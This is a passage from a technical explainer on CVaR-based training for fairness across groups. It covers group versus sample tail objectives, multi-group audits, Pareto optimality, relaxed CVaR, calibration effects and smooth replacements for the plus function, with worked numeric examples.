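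The drawback is that their bound on the error shrinks slowly as data grows. With d features and n examples, it shrinks at best like n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten features, halving it takes 2,048 times as much data. They consider the bound pessimistic, since the method did well in their tests with many features. Using only the features that matter also helps. For example, someone who wants even performance across regions can define the subpopulations by location alone.

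The method also assumes that people with the same features have the same distribution of labels in every group. Duchi and colleagues give predicting reoffending as an example where this may not hold. If x is the type of crime, income and location, which the data lacks, may affect reoffending and differ between racial groups. They extend the method to allow for a limited effect of such hidden variables. As that limit grows, the objective approaches the sample-level one, whose guarantee doesn't need this assumption.

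### Testing a finished model on many groups

CVaR over groups is also useful for checking a model after training. An auditor who combines attributes such as sex, race and age soon has many groups to check, since 20 yes-or-no attributes give about a million. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) study how many examples such an audit needs.

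A fairness audit usually looks for the largest gap, where a group's gap is the absolute difference between its rate of some outcome, such as false positives, and the average rate over all groups. With K equally common groups, telling a largest gap of zero from one of at least ε provably takes on the order of K/ε² randomly drawn examples. An audit can instead test the CVaR of the gaps, which is roughly the mean gap among the fraction α of groups with the largest gaps. For fixed α and ε, this takes on the order of √K examples, and no test on random samples can improve on that order when the groups have equal weight. With a million groups, ignoring constants, the CVaR test needs a thousand examples instead of a million.

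The test needs fewer examples because it estimates the variance of the rates across groups instead of each group's rate. This variance is at least α times the square of the CVaR. To estimate it, the auditor needs pairs of examples from the same group. With K equally common groups, such pairs start to appear after about √K random draws, for the same reason that shared birthdays turn up in fairly small gatherings.

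An auditor who can choose whom to sample needs even fewer examples if they pick groups at random and draw two examples from each. The number needed is on the order of 1/(ε⁴α²), however many groups there are. This result requires that no single group has much weight, and the factor ε⁴ means that small gaps take many examples to detect. For random sampling, too, the advantage over the usual audit disappears once ε falls below about K^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million groups.

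Testing the CVaR of the gaps is easier than testing the largest gap, but it gives a weaker assurance. The CVaR never exceeds the largest gap, so a large CVaR proves that some group has a large gap. But a single group can have a large gap while the CVaR stays small. With 1,000 equal groups and α = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 in one group adds only 0.005 to the CVaR. Because the gaps are absolute differences, the tail can also include groups that the model treats better than average.

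### Choosing by the labels available

If the training data has reliable labels for the groups that matter, group-level CVaR is the natural choice. It targets those groups directly, and averaging within them reduces the effect of noisy examples. Weighting groups equally protects a small group as strongly as a large one, while weighting them by their share of the data emphasizes the number of people affected. If losses are likely to vary widely within a group, finer labels help, as long as each subgroup has enough examples for a stable mean.

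If the group labels are missing but a few recorded features separate the groups well, the method of Duchi and colleagues is a better fit, especially when the outcomes are noisy. Sample-level CVaR remains the option when the groups are unknown or may emerge only after the model is in use. It needs fairly clean labels y and an α no larger than the data share of the smallest group worth protecting.

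Some organisations are allowed to use group labels to check a model but not to train it. According to Duchi and colleagues, US lenders may ask applicants about race only to demonstrate compliance with anti-discrimination rules. These lenders could train a model with sample-level CVaR and then use the group labels to test it.

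## How does a model trained on the tail differ from one trained on the average?

Average-case training gives each of K equal groups a gradient weight of 1/K, while group-level CVaR gives 1/(αK) to each group whose loss is above the threshold and zero to the rest.

The average-case weights are fixed, while the CVaR weights change with the current losses. If training lowers group 9's loss from 0.60 to 0.28 and group 8 stays at 0.30, group 8 replaces group 9 in the tail. All the groups share the parameters θ, so a step that lowers the tail's loss can raise the loss of a group that has no weight. That group gets weight only when its loss reaches the threshold.

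The two methods also converge to different values of θ. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all ten groups sum to zero. At a minimum of CVaR with two groups clearly in the tail, only those two groups' gradients have to sum to zero, and the other eight can point in any direction. A small change to θ might lower all eight of those groups' losses while barely raising CVaR, but CVaR training won't make that change because it doesn't lower CVaR.

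### Three models and two objectives

Suppose training could reach two other models besides A.

| Model | Groups 1–8 | Group 9 | Group 10 | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.302 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.30 each | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 each | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Average-case training prefers A. CVaR prefers B to A, but it gives B and C the same score.

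Going from A to B lowers the loss of group 10 by 0.35 and that of group 9 by 0.15, but it raises the mean loss of the other eight groups from 0.19 to 0.30 and triples group 1's loss. The overall mean rises by only 0.038, assuming the groups keep their proportions. If groups 9 and 10 together made up more than 31% of the data in use, instead of 20%, B would also have the lower average loss.

### When the two objectives agree

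Some problems don't force a choice like the one between A and B. *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2021) considers groups that have different inputs but the same probability of each label for a given input. For common losses, the best prediction for an input is the same whichever group has the most weight. A flexible enough model can therefore minimise all the group losses at once, so average-case training and group-level CVaR have the same solution. A conflict arises if the model is too limited to do this, or if people with the same recorded features tend to have different labels in different groups.

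The objectives also agree when most losses are zero. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* considers the case where no losses are negative and at least a share 1 − α of them are zero. It shows that the best threshold is then zero and CVaR is the mean loss divided by α. For example, if a network fits all but 5% of its training examples perfectly, its sample-level CVaR at α = 0.1 is ten times its average loss, and the two gradients point in the same direction.

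A similar result holds when the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Mistakes fill the tail first, so sample-level CVaR is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. The classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest CVaR, as *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) points out. If every available classifier is wrong on more than a share α of the examples, CVaR is 1 for all of them and cannot rank them, a case that *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) also describes.

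Zhai and colleagues avoid this result by choosing at random among several classifiers for each prediction. In their example, five classifiers are each 90% accurate, and no two are wrong on the same example. A random choice among the five is still 90% accurate on average, but its chance of error on any example is at most 0.2, so CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 1 to 0.2.

The result about mistakes does not apply to group-level CVaR, because a group's error rate can be any fraction. If the losses of A and B were error rates, A would make fewer mistakes overall, but B would have the lower CVaR.

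### Why CVaR cannot tell B from C

Groups 1 to 8 lie below the threshold in both B and C, so their losses don't affect the CVaR. All eight losses could rise to 0.45 and the CVaR would stay at 0.50, although the mean would reach 0.46. Above 0.45 they would enter the tail and raise the CVaR, so the threshold limits how much worse these groups can get without penalty.

In economics terms, a model is Pareto optimal if no other available model lowers some group's loss without raising another's. C is not Pareto optimal, because B is better for eight groups and worse for none. A model is weakly Pareto optimal if no other available model lowers every group's loss. C can still be weakly Pareto optimal, because B doesn't lower the loss for groups 9 and 10.

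Any model that minimises group-level CVaR is weakly Pareto optimal, because lowering every group's loss would lower CVaR. But if several models tie for the lowest CVaR, some may not be Pareto optimal. Average-case training doesn't have this problem, because it gives every group a positive weight. Papadaki and colleagues warn that the harm to groups outside the tail can be especially large where the inputs fully determine the labels.

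Other researchers had found the same weakness in training on the worst group alone. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) observes that with more than two groups, models that tie for the lowest worst-group error can have very different errors on the other groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) addresses this weakness by considering only Pareto optimal models, which it describes as doing "no unnecessary harm", and picking the one with the lowest worst-group loss.

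A stricter rule compares two models on their worst group, then on their second-worst, and so on until they differ. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses this rule to break ties, but applies it to each group's relative improvement instead of its loss. If we compare B and C by loss, the rule picks B at the third comparison, where B's loss is 0.30 and C's is 0.40. However, the rule rejects any increase in the worst loss, however small, even if all the other groups gain a great deal.

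### Mixing the average back in

Papadaki and colleagues instead give the average a share w of the objective, which they call relaxed CVaR:

minimise over θ: (1 − w) · CVaR + w · mean loss

Model B scores 0.50 − 0.16w and C scores 0.50 − 0.08w, so B is better than C for any w above zero. Model A scores 0.75 − 0.448w and beats B only when w exceeds about 0.87. The exact value of w hardly matters in this example, but it does in general, and Papadaki and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers. In their experiments, w had a large effect when α was small and almost none when α was large, because the tail then contained most of the data.

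With relaxed CVaR, a group below the threshold has a weight of w/K, and a group above it has a weight of (1 − w)/(αK) + w/K. For ten groups with α = 0.2 and w = 0.1, these weights are 0.01 and 0.46. A change that slightly raises group 10's loss therefore lowers the objective only if it also reduces the total loss of the groups outside the tail by more than 46 times as much.

Proper Pareto optimality, which Arthur Geoffrion defined in 1968, adds this limit on trade-offs to ordinary Pareto optimality. A model is properly Pareto optimal if it is Pareto optimal and there is a finite number M such that any other model that lowers one group's loss raises some other group's loss by at least 1/M of that reduction. The condition rules out models for which a tiny increase in one group's loss would allow an almost unlimited reduction in another's.

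Every minimiser of relaxed CVaR meets this condition. The relaxed CVaR of any alternative model is its weighted loss under the allowed group weights that make that loss highest. Under the same weights, the minimiser's weighted loss is at most its own relaxed CVaR, which is no higher than the alternative's. Switching to the alternative therefore cannot lower the weighted loss, so the weighted increases in group losses must at least equal the weighted decreases. At most K − 1 groups can share the increases, so M can be K − 1 times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, or 9 · 46 = 414 in this example. Plain CVaR gives no such bound because its smallest weight is zero. Papadaki and colleagues also call their solutions "properly" Pareto optimal, but the condition they state is ordinary Pareto optimality.

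A small w also limits how much CVaR can rise. The minimiser of relaxed CVaR can have a higher CVaR than a model that minimises CVaR alone, but by at most w/(1 − w) times the amount by which its mean loss is lower. At w = 0.1, the increase in CVaR is at most one ninth of the reduction in mean loss. The guarantee for unlabelled groups still requires computing the finished model's CVaR on its own, because the relaxed objective is lower than CVaR. At w = 0.5, for example, B's relaxed objective is 0.42, although its two worst groups have a mean loss of 0.50.

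Blind Pareto fairness, the method of Martinez and colleagues, has almost the same objective but frames it as a game. An adversary gives each training example a multiplier, and the model minimises the weighted loss. The multipliers must average α and lie between a small floor φ and 1. With φ = 0, the adversary gives the worst fraction α of the examples a multiplier of 1 and the rest 0, which is sample-level CVaR. With a positive floor, every example has some weight in the loss.

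Papadaki and colleagues show that blind Pareto fairness and relaxed CVaR nearly coincide when φ is close to zero. The two objectives match exactly if relaxed CVaR uses w = φ/α and a tail fraction of (α − φ)/(1 − φ), because both then allow the same largest and smallest weights. For α = 0.2 and φ = 0.02, this means w = 0.1 and a tail of 18.4%. Blind Pareto fairness has to store and update a multiplier for every example, while relaxed CVaR needs only the threshold, so relaxed CVaR is easier to train on data spread over many hospitals or devices.

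The floor made a difference on the Adult dataset, which contains about 48,000 records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Martinez and colleagues compared their method, blind Pareto fairness, with the earlier objective of Hashimoto and colleagues, which has no floor. The two did equally well on the worst-off examples, but blind Pareto fairness had a lower loss on the rest, especially when the tail was small.

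### Fewer examples behind each step

Tail training also makes gradients noisier, and mixing in the average does little to fix this. Suppose a mini-batch holds m examples and the threshold is correct. At the sample level, only about αm examples affect the gradient for θ. With m = 32 and α = 0.1, that is about three examples, and 3% of batches contain no such examples. At α = 0.01, 72% of batches contain none.

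Each example that does count has its gradient multiplied by 1/α. If the gradients of the tail examples have mean ḡ and variance σ², the variance of the mini-batch estimate is

(σ² + (1 − α) · |ḡ|²) / (αm)

An ordinary average over m such examples has variance σ²/m. The variance of the estimate is therefore at least 1/α times as large, and the term with ḡ adds more because the number of tail examples varies from batch to batch. In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) consider this variance a likely reason why direct mini-batch training on CVaR fails, especially for deep networks.

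Tail training also wastes computation, because an example's loss has to be computed before we know whether the example belongs to the tail. Pieraccini and Vanzan (2025), in *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization*, work on engineering problems where computing each loss requires solving a differential equation, so discarding an example wastes a lot of computation. They use a faster, approximate model to find inputs that are likely to lie in the tail, then sample those more often. Curi and colleagues start with ordinary sampling and gradually shift towards examples with high losses.

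Better sampling reduces the noise in each step, but it doesn't add data to the tail. For losses between 0 and 1 and a finite set of candidate models, Curi and colleagues show that the error in estimating CVaR from N examples is at most proportional to 1/(α√N). By this bound, training at α = 0.1 needs 100 times as much data as average-case training for the same precision.

### Less confident predictions

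Sample-level CVaR also changes what a classifier's probabilities mean. A common loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so if a label is correct 90% of the time, the best prediction is 0.9.

Take a problem with two labels in which every input has a likely label that is correct 90% of the time, and nothing in the input helps to predict the exceptions. The model gives the likely label a probability p. The best p for sample-level CVaR depends on α:

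| α | Best p | CVaR at best p | CVaR at p = 0.9 | Mean loss at best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.362 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.655 | 0.398 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0.693 |

The exceptions have the highest losses, so they enter the tail first. At α = 0.4 they make up a quarter of the tail, and the best prediction for the tail gives the usual label a probability of 0.75. At α = 0.2 they make up half of the tail, and the best model gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for every input, even though guessing the usual label would be right nine times out of ten. Any smaller α gives the same result.

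Martinez and colleagues prove that this collapse to a uniform classifier happens whenever α is at or below a critical value. The critical value is the probability of each input's least likely label, averaged over the inputs and multiplied by the number of labels. In the example, this is 2 · 0.1 = 0.2.

This is because a tail of this size can contain a subset of the data in which all labels are equally common for every input. On that subset, no model can do better than predicting equal probabilities, so no model can have a CVaR below the logarithm of the number of labels. The uniform classifier has this loss on every example, so its CVaR is the lowest possible. A similar result holds for the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

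If the inputs almost determine the labels, the critical value is close to zero and the problem rarely matters. On the Adult dataset, Martinez and colleagues saw the collapse at a tail fraction α of about 0.3. Between α = 0.4 and α = 0.15, their model's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 62.3% for white people and from 88.0% to 67.5% for Black people. They measured accuracy by drawing a label at random according to the predicted probabilities, so a uniform classifier would score 50%.

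Well above the critical value, the predicted probabilities can still differ from the true ones. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* gives an example with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5. Once the model gives the likely label a probability of about 0.61, that label's loss falls to 0.5 and no longer counts. Raising the probability further would only increase the loss on the other label, so the best prediction is 0.61 and 0.39. This prediction would also be best if the likely label's true probability were 0.7 or 0.99, so it no longer shows how certain that label is. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the true probabilities are not the optimal prediction for an input whenever some of its possible labels have a loss above the threshold and others below it.

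Mixing in the average helps only gradually. In the example with 90% labels and α = 0.2, setting w = 0.1 raises the best p from 0.50 to 0.54, and w = 0.5 raises it to 0.70.

Group-level CVaR avoids most of this because it averages each group's losses before applying the threshold, so it can't pick out the exceptions. If a given input has the same label probabilities in every group, truthful predictions are still best. If those probabilities differ between groups and the model can't tell the groups apart, its predictions lean towards the label frequencies of the groups in the tail.

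### When the costs are worth paying

In some uses, less confident predictions are part of the protection. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, the loss when the unlikely label occurs falls from 1.61 to 0.93. This helps when one severe error does more harm than many small improvements can offset, as in choosing a medical treatment. It is less useful when a doctor or another program will weigh the predicted probability against the consequences of each decision, because caution is then applied twice, once in the prediction and again in the decision. Group-level CVaR suits that use better if group labels exist.

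If they don't, the extra loss from protecting unknown groups is bounded. Let α be the share of the smallest group that matters. Martinez and colleagues show that the worst group's loss under sample-level training exceeds the best achievable worst-group loss by at most the lowest sample-level CVaR minus the lowest mean loss. In the example with 90% labels, this difference is 0.237 at α = 0.4 and 0.368 at α = 0.2, so a larger α gives a tighter bound and more accurate probabilities.

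The credal learning paper illustrates the case for tail-averse decisions with a simulated car that can take a short route through hazards or a longer safe one. The short route is better on average, but the car crashes on about 27% of those trips. A planner that maximises the average reward always takes the short route. A planner that minimises CVaR takes the safe route once its data includes enough crashes. While the data contains no crashes, it also takes the short route, because the data has no tail of bad outcomes to avoid.

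## Why is the plus function a problem for gradient descent, and what can replace it?

The plus function max(0, x) has slope 0 for negative x and slope 1 for positive x, so it has a kink at x = 0, where gradient descent has no single slope to use. In the CVaR objective, x is R_g(θ) − c, the gap between a group's loss and the threshold, so the kink is where a group enters or leaves the tail.

### Switching a group on and off

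For model A with α = 0.25, the best threshold is 0.30 and each group above it has a weight of 0.4. Group 8's gradient gets the same weight as that of group 10, whose loss is 0.90, if group 8's loss is 0.301, but no weight if it is 0.299. Mini-batch noise can easily cause a difference that small.

The plus function has a kink where a group's loss equals the threshold, and any slope t between 0 and 1 is a subgradient there. Subgradient descent is gradient descent that uses any of these slopes at a kink. Group 8's exact CVaR weight of 0.2 corresponds to t = 1/2. But its computed loss almost never equals the threshold exactly, so in practice its weight is either 0.4 or 0, and training can reach 0.2 only as an average over many steps.

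The threshold c behaves similarly. Suppose the losses stay fixed and only c changes, with a step size of 0.1. The objective's slope in c jumps from −0.2 to +0.2 at c = 0.30, so a step from 0.29 goes to 0.31, the next goes back to 0.29, and this repeats forever. The steps don't get shorter because the slope doesn't flatten near the minimum.

The harm here is small, since the objective is 0.662 at both points and 0.66 at the minimum. The average of the two thresholds is exactly 0.30. Shrinking the steps over time or averaging the results of many steps therefore solves much of the problem.

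### What subgradient descent achieves with the kink

Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, proved a guarantee for this kind of averaging at the sample level. They assume that every loss is convex in θ, lies between 0 and 1 and has a gradient no longer than G. No two allowed parameter vectors may be further apart than D. The algorithm takes one subgradient step in θ and c for each of n examples and returns the average of the parameter vectors along the way. On new data, the expected CVaR of the result exceeds the lowest possible CVaR by at most

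M · √(D² + 1) / √n, where M = max(1, √(G² + (1 − α)²) / α)

M is the length of the longest possible subgradient. The error shrinks like 1/√n, as in the standard guarantee for average-case training, so the kink doesn't slow the rate of convergence. Training on the tail does increase the constant: with G = D = 1 and α = 0.1, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 36,000 examples, compared with 200 at α = 1.

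*Noisy Linear Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for CV@R Statistical Learning* (Kalogerias, 2021) shows that even steps of a fixed size can work well. The result covers smooth, strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, and some losses that aren't convex. The expected gap to the best objective value shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor. Smaller steps lower the floor, while a smaller α raises it in proportion to 1/α².

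The proof makes two demanding assumptions. More than a share α of the losses must lie above the threshold throughout training, and the gradient of the expected objective must change gradually. The second can hold despite the kink if the losses are spread out continuously, because averaging over them smooths the objective. Model A, however, has only ten group losses, and the slope in c jumps by 0.4 each time c passes one, so the kink matters most for group-level CVaR with few groups.

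### What the kink costs

A function has a curvature bound L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. With exact gradients, a step size of 1/L then never increases the function's value, and the steps become shorter as the gradient shrinks. The plus function has no such bound, because its slope changes from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily short distance. Training with a fixed step size can therefore keep stepping back and forth across the minimum.

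The lack of a curvature bound also rules out faster methods. For a convex function with such a bound and exact gradients, the error after T steps of gradient descent falls like 1/T. Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries over part of the previous step, improves this to 1/T². With a kink, the worst-case guarantee for subgradient descent is 1/√T. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10 steps with acceleration, 100 with ordinary gradient descent and 10,000 with subgradient descent. The difference is much smaller in mini-batch training, where gradient noise alone can limit the rate to about 1/√T.

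Another problem is proving that a model will do well on new data. Soma and Yoshida's guarantee requires each example to be new when the algorithm uses it, so that the current parameters don't depend on it. This is no longer true on a second pass through the data. For repeated passes, Soma and Yoshida use an argument by Hardt, Recht and Singer that compares two training runs whose datasets differ in one example. If the objective is convex and has a curvature bound, the two runs don't move further apart when both take a small enough step on the same example. They can move apart only on steps that use the differing example, so no single example can affect the result much.

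This argument fails at a kink. In the earlier example, two runs with thresholds of 0.299 and 0.301 step in opposite directions, to 0.319 and 0.281, so a single step increases the distance between the thresholds from 0.002 to 0.038.

Smoothing the objective lets Soma and Yoshida prove a bound for any number of passes. This bound is at most 2.9 times the single-pass bound if the losses themselves have bounded curvature and the steps are small enough. Their proof doesn't rule out that the unsmoothed method also generalises well over many passes.

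For neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, researchers usually prove that training reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. With a kink, there may be no such point near the minimum. In the threshold example, the slope is always at least 0.2 away from zero. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* that ordinary mini-batch gradient descent on a smoothed CVaR brings the gradient's length below ε after on the order of 1/ε⁴ example gradients. This rate matches the standard one for smooth average-case training, although the constant grows as α and the smoothing width shrink.

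*Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. Most deep learning uses some form of momentum, such as the Adam optimiser. For a class of problems that includes group-level CVaR, the best earlier guarantee was for plain gradient steps on the unsmoothed objective, and it needed on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps. Chen and colleagues smoothed the outer function, which here is the plus function, and obtained a guarantee for momentum with on the order of 1/ε⁵ steps. Halving ε takes 32 times as many steps under the new guarantee, instead of 64. Momentum may still work in practice on the unsmoothed objective, even without a guarantee.

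Some experimental evidence suggests that smoothing helps. Jin and colleagues trained the same image network with CVaR and with their smoothed version, at α = 0.02, on two tasks: estimating people's ages from more than 160,000 photographs, and classifying images from ten unequally common classes. They tuned the step size separately for each method and measured the exact CVaR in every run. It spiked many times in the unsmoothed runs and ended clearly higher than in the smoothed ones.

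Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the kink, but noise could also explain part of it. With mini-batches of 128 and a correct threshold, only two or three examples per batch contribute to the unsmoothed gradient for θ. Smoothing also gives weight to examples below the threshold, so the gradient averages over more examples.

### Functions that round the kink

The most common replacement is softplus:

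μ · log(1 + exp(x/μ))

The smoothing width μ sets how far the rounding extends. The slope of softplus is 1/(1 + exp(−x/μ)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at the kink, x = 0. The slope changes fastest there, at a rate of 1/(4μ), so the curvature never exceeds 1/(4μ). Softplus always lies above the plus function. The error is largest at the kink, where it is μ · log 2, or about 0.693μ, and it is below 0.007μ at a distance of 5μ.

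Beiser, Keith and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, write softplus as x + μ · log(1 + exp(−x/μ)). This equals μ · log(1 + exp(x/μ)) but is safer to compute when x is positive. With x = 0.6 and μ = 0.005, exp(x/μ) is exp(120), which is too large for the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, whereas exp(−x/μ) is exp(−120), which can safely round to zero. For negative x, μ · log(1 + exp(x/μ)) is safer.

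Alexander, Coleman and Li used a piecewise quadratic in 2006 for portfolios of financial derivatives. It joins the two straight parts of the plus function with a piece of a parabola:

- 0 for x ≤ −μ
- (x + μ)²/(4μ) for x between −μ and μ
- x for x ≥ μ

The slope of the piecewise quadratic function rises linearly from 0 at x = −μ to 1 at x = μ, so its curvature is at most 1/(2μ). The largest error is μ/4, again at x = 0, and the error is zero when |x| ≥ μ. Soma and Yoshida state a looser curvature bound of 2/μ for both functions. A step size based on that bound could be several times smaller than necessary.

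With this function and μ = 0.05, the threshold in the earlier example converges to 0.30 instead of jumping back and forth. Starting from c = 0.29 with the same step size of 0.1, it moves to 0.298 and then to 0.2996, covering four fifths of the remaining distance at each step.

Chen and colleagues use the Moreau envelope, a general method for smoothing a function. For each x, it finds the point v that minimises the original function at v plus a penalty for the squared distance from x. With a parameter of 2μ, the envelope of the plus function is

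min over v of max(0, v) + (x − v)²/(4μ)

The minimum is 0 for x ≤ 0, x²/(4μ) for x between 0 and 2μ, and x − μ for larger x. The envelope lies below the plus function by at most μ, and its curvature is at most 1/(2μ).

Kalogerias smooths the objective by adding noise instead of changing the formula. Before comparing a loss with the threshold, the algorithm subtracts from the loss a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation μ. Each example still either contributes to the gradient or doesn't, but the probability that it contributes rises gradually with its loss. On average, this is the same as replacing the plus function with a smooth function whose slope is Φ(x/μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This smooth function is at most 0.399μ above the plus function, and its curvature is at most 0.399/μ.

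In the smoothed CVaR of Jin and colleagues, the replacement also depends on the tail fraction:

μ · log(1 − α + α · exp(x/μ))

It equals the plus function at x = 0 and lies below it everywhere else. For α up to 0.5, the difference approaches its largest value, μ · log(1/α), as x grows. At α = 0.02 this is 3.9μ.

| Replacement | Slope at x | Largest error | Curvature bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 1/(1 + exp(−x/μ)) | 0.693μ above | 1/(4μ) |
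| Piecewise quadratic | (x + μ)/(2μ), kept between 0 and 1 | μ/4 above | 1/(2μ) |
| Moreau envelope, parameter 2μ | x/(2μ), kept between 0 and 1 | μ below | 1/(2μ) |
| Normal noise | Φ(x/μ) | 0.399μ above | 0.399/μ |
| Jin and colleagues | 1/(1 + ((1 − α)/α) · exp(−x/μ)) | μ · log(1/α) below | 1/(4μ) |

All five functions are convex and never decrease, so the problem is still jointly convex in θ and c if the losses are convex. The curvature of the smoothed objective comes from both the group losses and the replacement function. If the group losses have gradients of norm at most G and curvature bound B, and the replacement has curvature bound κ, then for a fixed threshold the smoothed objective has curvature bound (B + κG²)/α in θ.

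μ has a different meaning for each function, so it is fairer to compare their largest errors at the same curvature bound, L. These are 0.125/L for the piecewise quadratic, 0.159/L for normal noise and 0.173/L for softplus. The Moreau envelope and the version by Jin and colleagues have much larger errors, but most of that error has no effect on the trained model.

### Shifted copies select the same model

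The Moreau envelope E with parameter 2μ is the piecewise quadratic Q moved to the right by μ, so E(x) = Q(x − μ). Replacing x with x − μ in the three pieces of Q gives the three pieces of E.

The trained threshold cancels this shift. The objective with the envelope is

c + (1/(αK)) · Σ_g E(R_g − c) = c + (1/(αK)) · Σ_g Q(R_g − (c + μ))

Now define a new threshold c′ = c + μ. The right-hand side becomes

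c′ + (1/(αK)) · Σ_g Q(R_g − c′) − μ

This is the objective with the piecewise quadratic, minus the constant μ, so both objectives have the same best θ. In model A with α = 0.25 and μ = 0.05, the piecewise quadratic has a best threshold of 0.30 and a lowest objective value of 0.665, while the envelope has 0.25 and 0.615. The groups' weights are the same with both functions. If the two starting thresholds also differ by μ, gradient descent with the same step sizes takes the same path through θ.

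The smoothed CVaR of Jin and colleagues passes the same test. Taking the factor 1 − α out of the logarithm gives

μ · log(1 − α + α · exp(x/μ)) = μ · log(1 + exp((x − a)/μ)) + μ · log(1 − α), where a = μ · log((1 − α)/α)

This is softplus shifted down by a constant and sideways by *a*. The best threshold changes to cancel the sideways shift, and the constant doesn't affect which θ is best. Softplus and the version by Jin and colleagues therefore give the same model for the same μ and α. In their experiments, with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.02, the best threshold is 0.39 lower than it would be with softplus.

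The equivalence requires a freely trained threshold and a fixed μ. If someone instead sets c to the ordinary quantile of the losses, the shift matters. At c = 0.30 in model A, for example, the piecewise quadratic gives group 8 half the full weight, but the envelope gives it none. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same smoothed CVaR as Jin and colleagues but trains μ along with θ and c. It keeps μ above a small positive floor because the objective's curvature is no longer bounded as μ approaches zero. Changing μ also changes the constants that separate this version from softplus, so the two may select different models.

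### A maximum over tail membership

All these functions have a common form, which also explains why some of them are equivalent. The plus function is itself a maximum:

max(0, x) = max over y in [0, 1] of y · x

If x is positive, the best y is 1, and if x is negative, it is 0. The kink exists because the best y jumps between these two ends. A smooth replacement adds a term that rewards values in between:

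max over y in [0, 1] of y · x + μ · h(y)

Here h is strictly concave, meaning its graph bends downwards everywhere. With h(y) = y(1 − y), setting the derivative in y to zero gives x + μ(1 − 2y) = 0, so the best y is (x + μ)/(2μ). If this falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearer endpoint is best. Substituting the best y into the expression gives the piecewise quadratic.

For softplus, h(y) = −y · log y − (1 − y) · log(1 − y). This is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability y, which measures how uncertain the event is. Setting the derivative, x + μ · log((1 − y)/y), to zero gives the best y as 1/(1 + exp(−x/μ)), and the maximum is μ · log(1 + exp(x/μ)).

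*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives both functions in this way for μ = 1 and calls the piecewise quadratic "sparseplus".

In both cases the best y is also the slope of the replacement. If x rises by a tiny amount δ, the term y · x rises by y · δ. The best y also changes slightly, but this has almost no effect on the value because the expression is flat in y at its maximum. *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (2018) states the same rule for a smoothed maximum over any number of options and bounds the error. Here, the replacement differs from the plus function by at most μ times the largest absolute value of h, which is 1/4 for y(1 − y) and log 2 for the entropy. This gives the errors in the table.

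The form also makes shifts easy to recognise, because adding a multiple of y to h has the same effect as adding a constant to x. For the Moreau envelope, h(y) is −y², which is y(1 − y) minus y. For the version by Jin and colleagues, h(y) is the entropy plus y · log α + (1 − y) · log(1 − α). This sum is never positive and is zero only at y = α, so their version in effect penalises any example whose y differs from α.

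The value y_g is the degree to which group g belongs to the tail. The group's weight in the gradient for θ is y_g/(αK), so it can't exceed the CVaR cap of 1/(αK). The slope of the smoothed objective in the threshold c is 1 − (1/(αK)) · Σ_g y_g. At the best threshold this slope is zero, so the y_g values add up to αK, which is 2.5 for ten groups and α = 0.25.

The next table shows these degrees for model A, using a width of 0.05 for the piecewise quadratic and 0.025 for softplus. These widths give both functions a curvature bound of 10.

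| | Exact CVaR | Piecewise quadratic | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 9 and 10, each | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Group 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Group 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Group 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Groups 1 to 5, together | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Best threshold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The piecewise quadratic matches the exact memberships here because only group 8 is within 0.05 of the threshold. A larger μ would put group 7 in the smoothed range too. The piecewise quadratic also gives group 8 its half membership at every step near the best threshold, while the plus function does so only on average.

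Softplus gives every group some weight, however low its loss, which partly fixes plain CVaR's failure to distinguish model B from model C. Lowering any group's loss lowers the softplus objective, so every model that minimises it is Pareto optimal. At α = 0.2 and μ = 0.01, the softplus objective is 0.500 for B and 0.502 for C, while the piecewise quadratic with the same μ gives 0.500 for both. But a group's softplus weight shrinks exponentially as its loss falls further below the threshold, so mixing in the average loss protects groups far below the threshold much more than softplus does.
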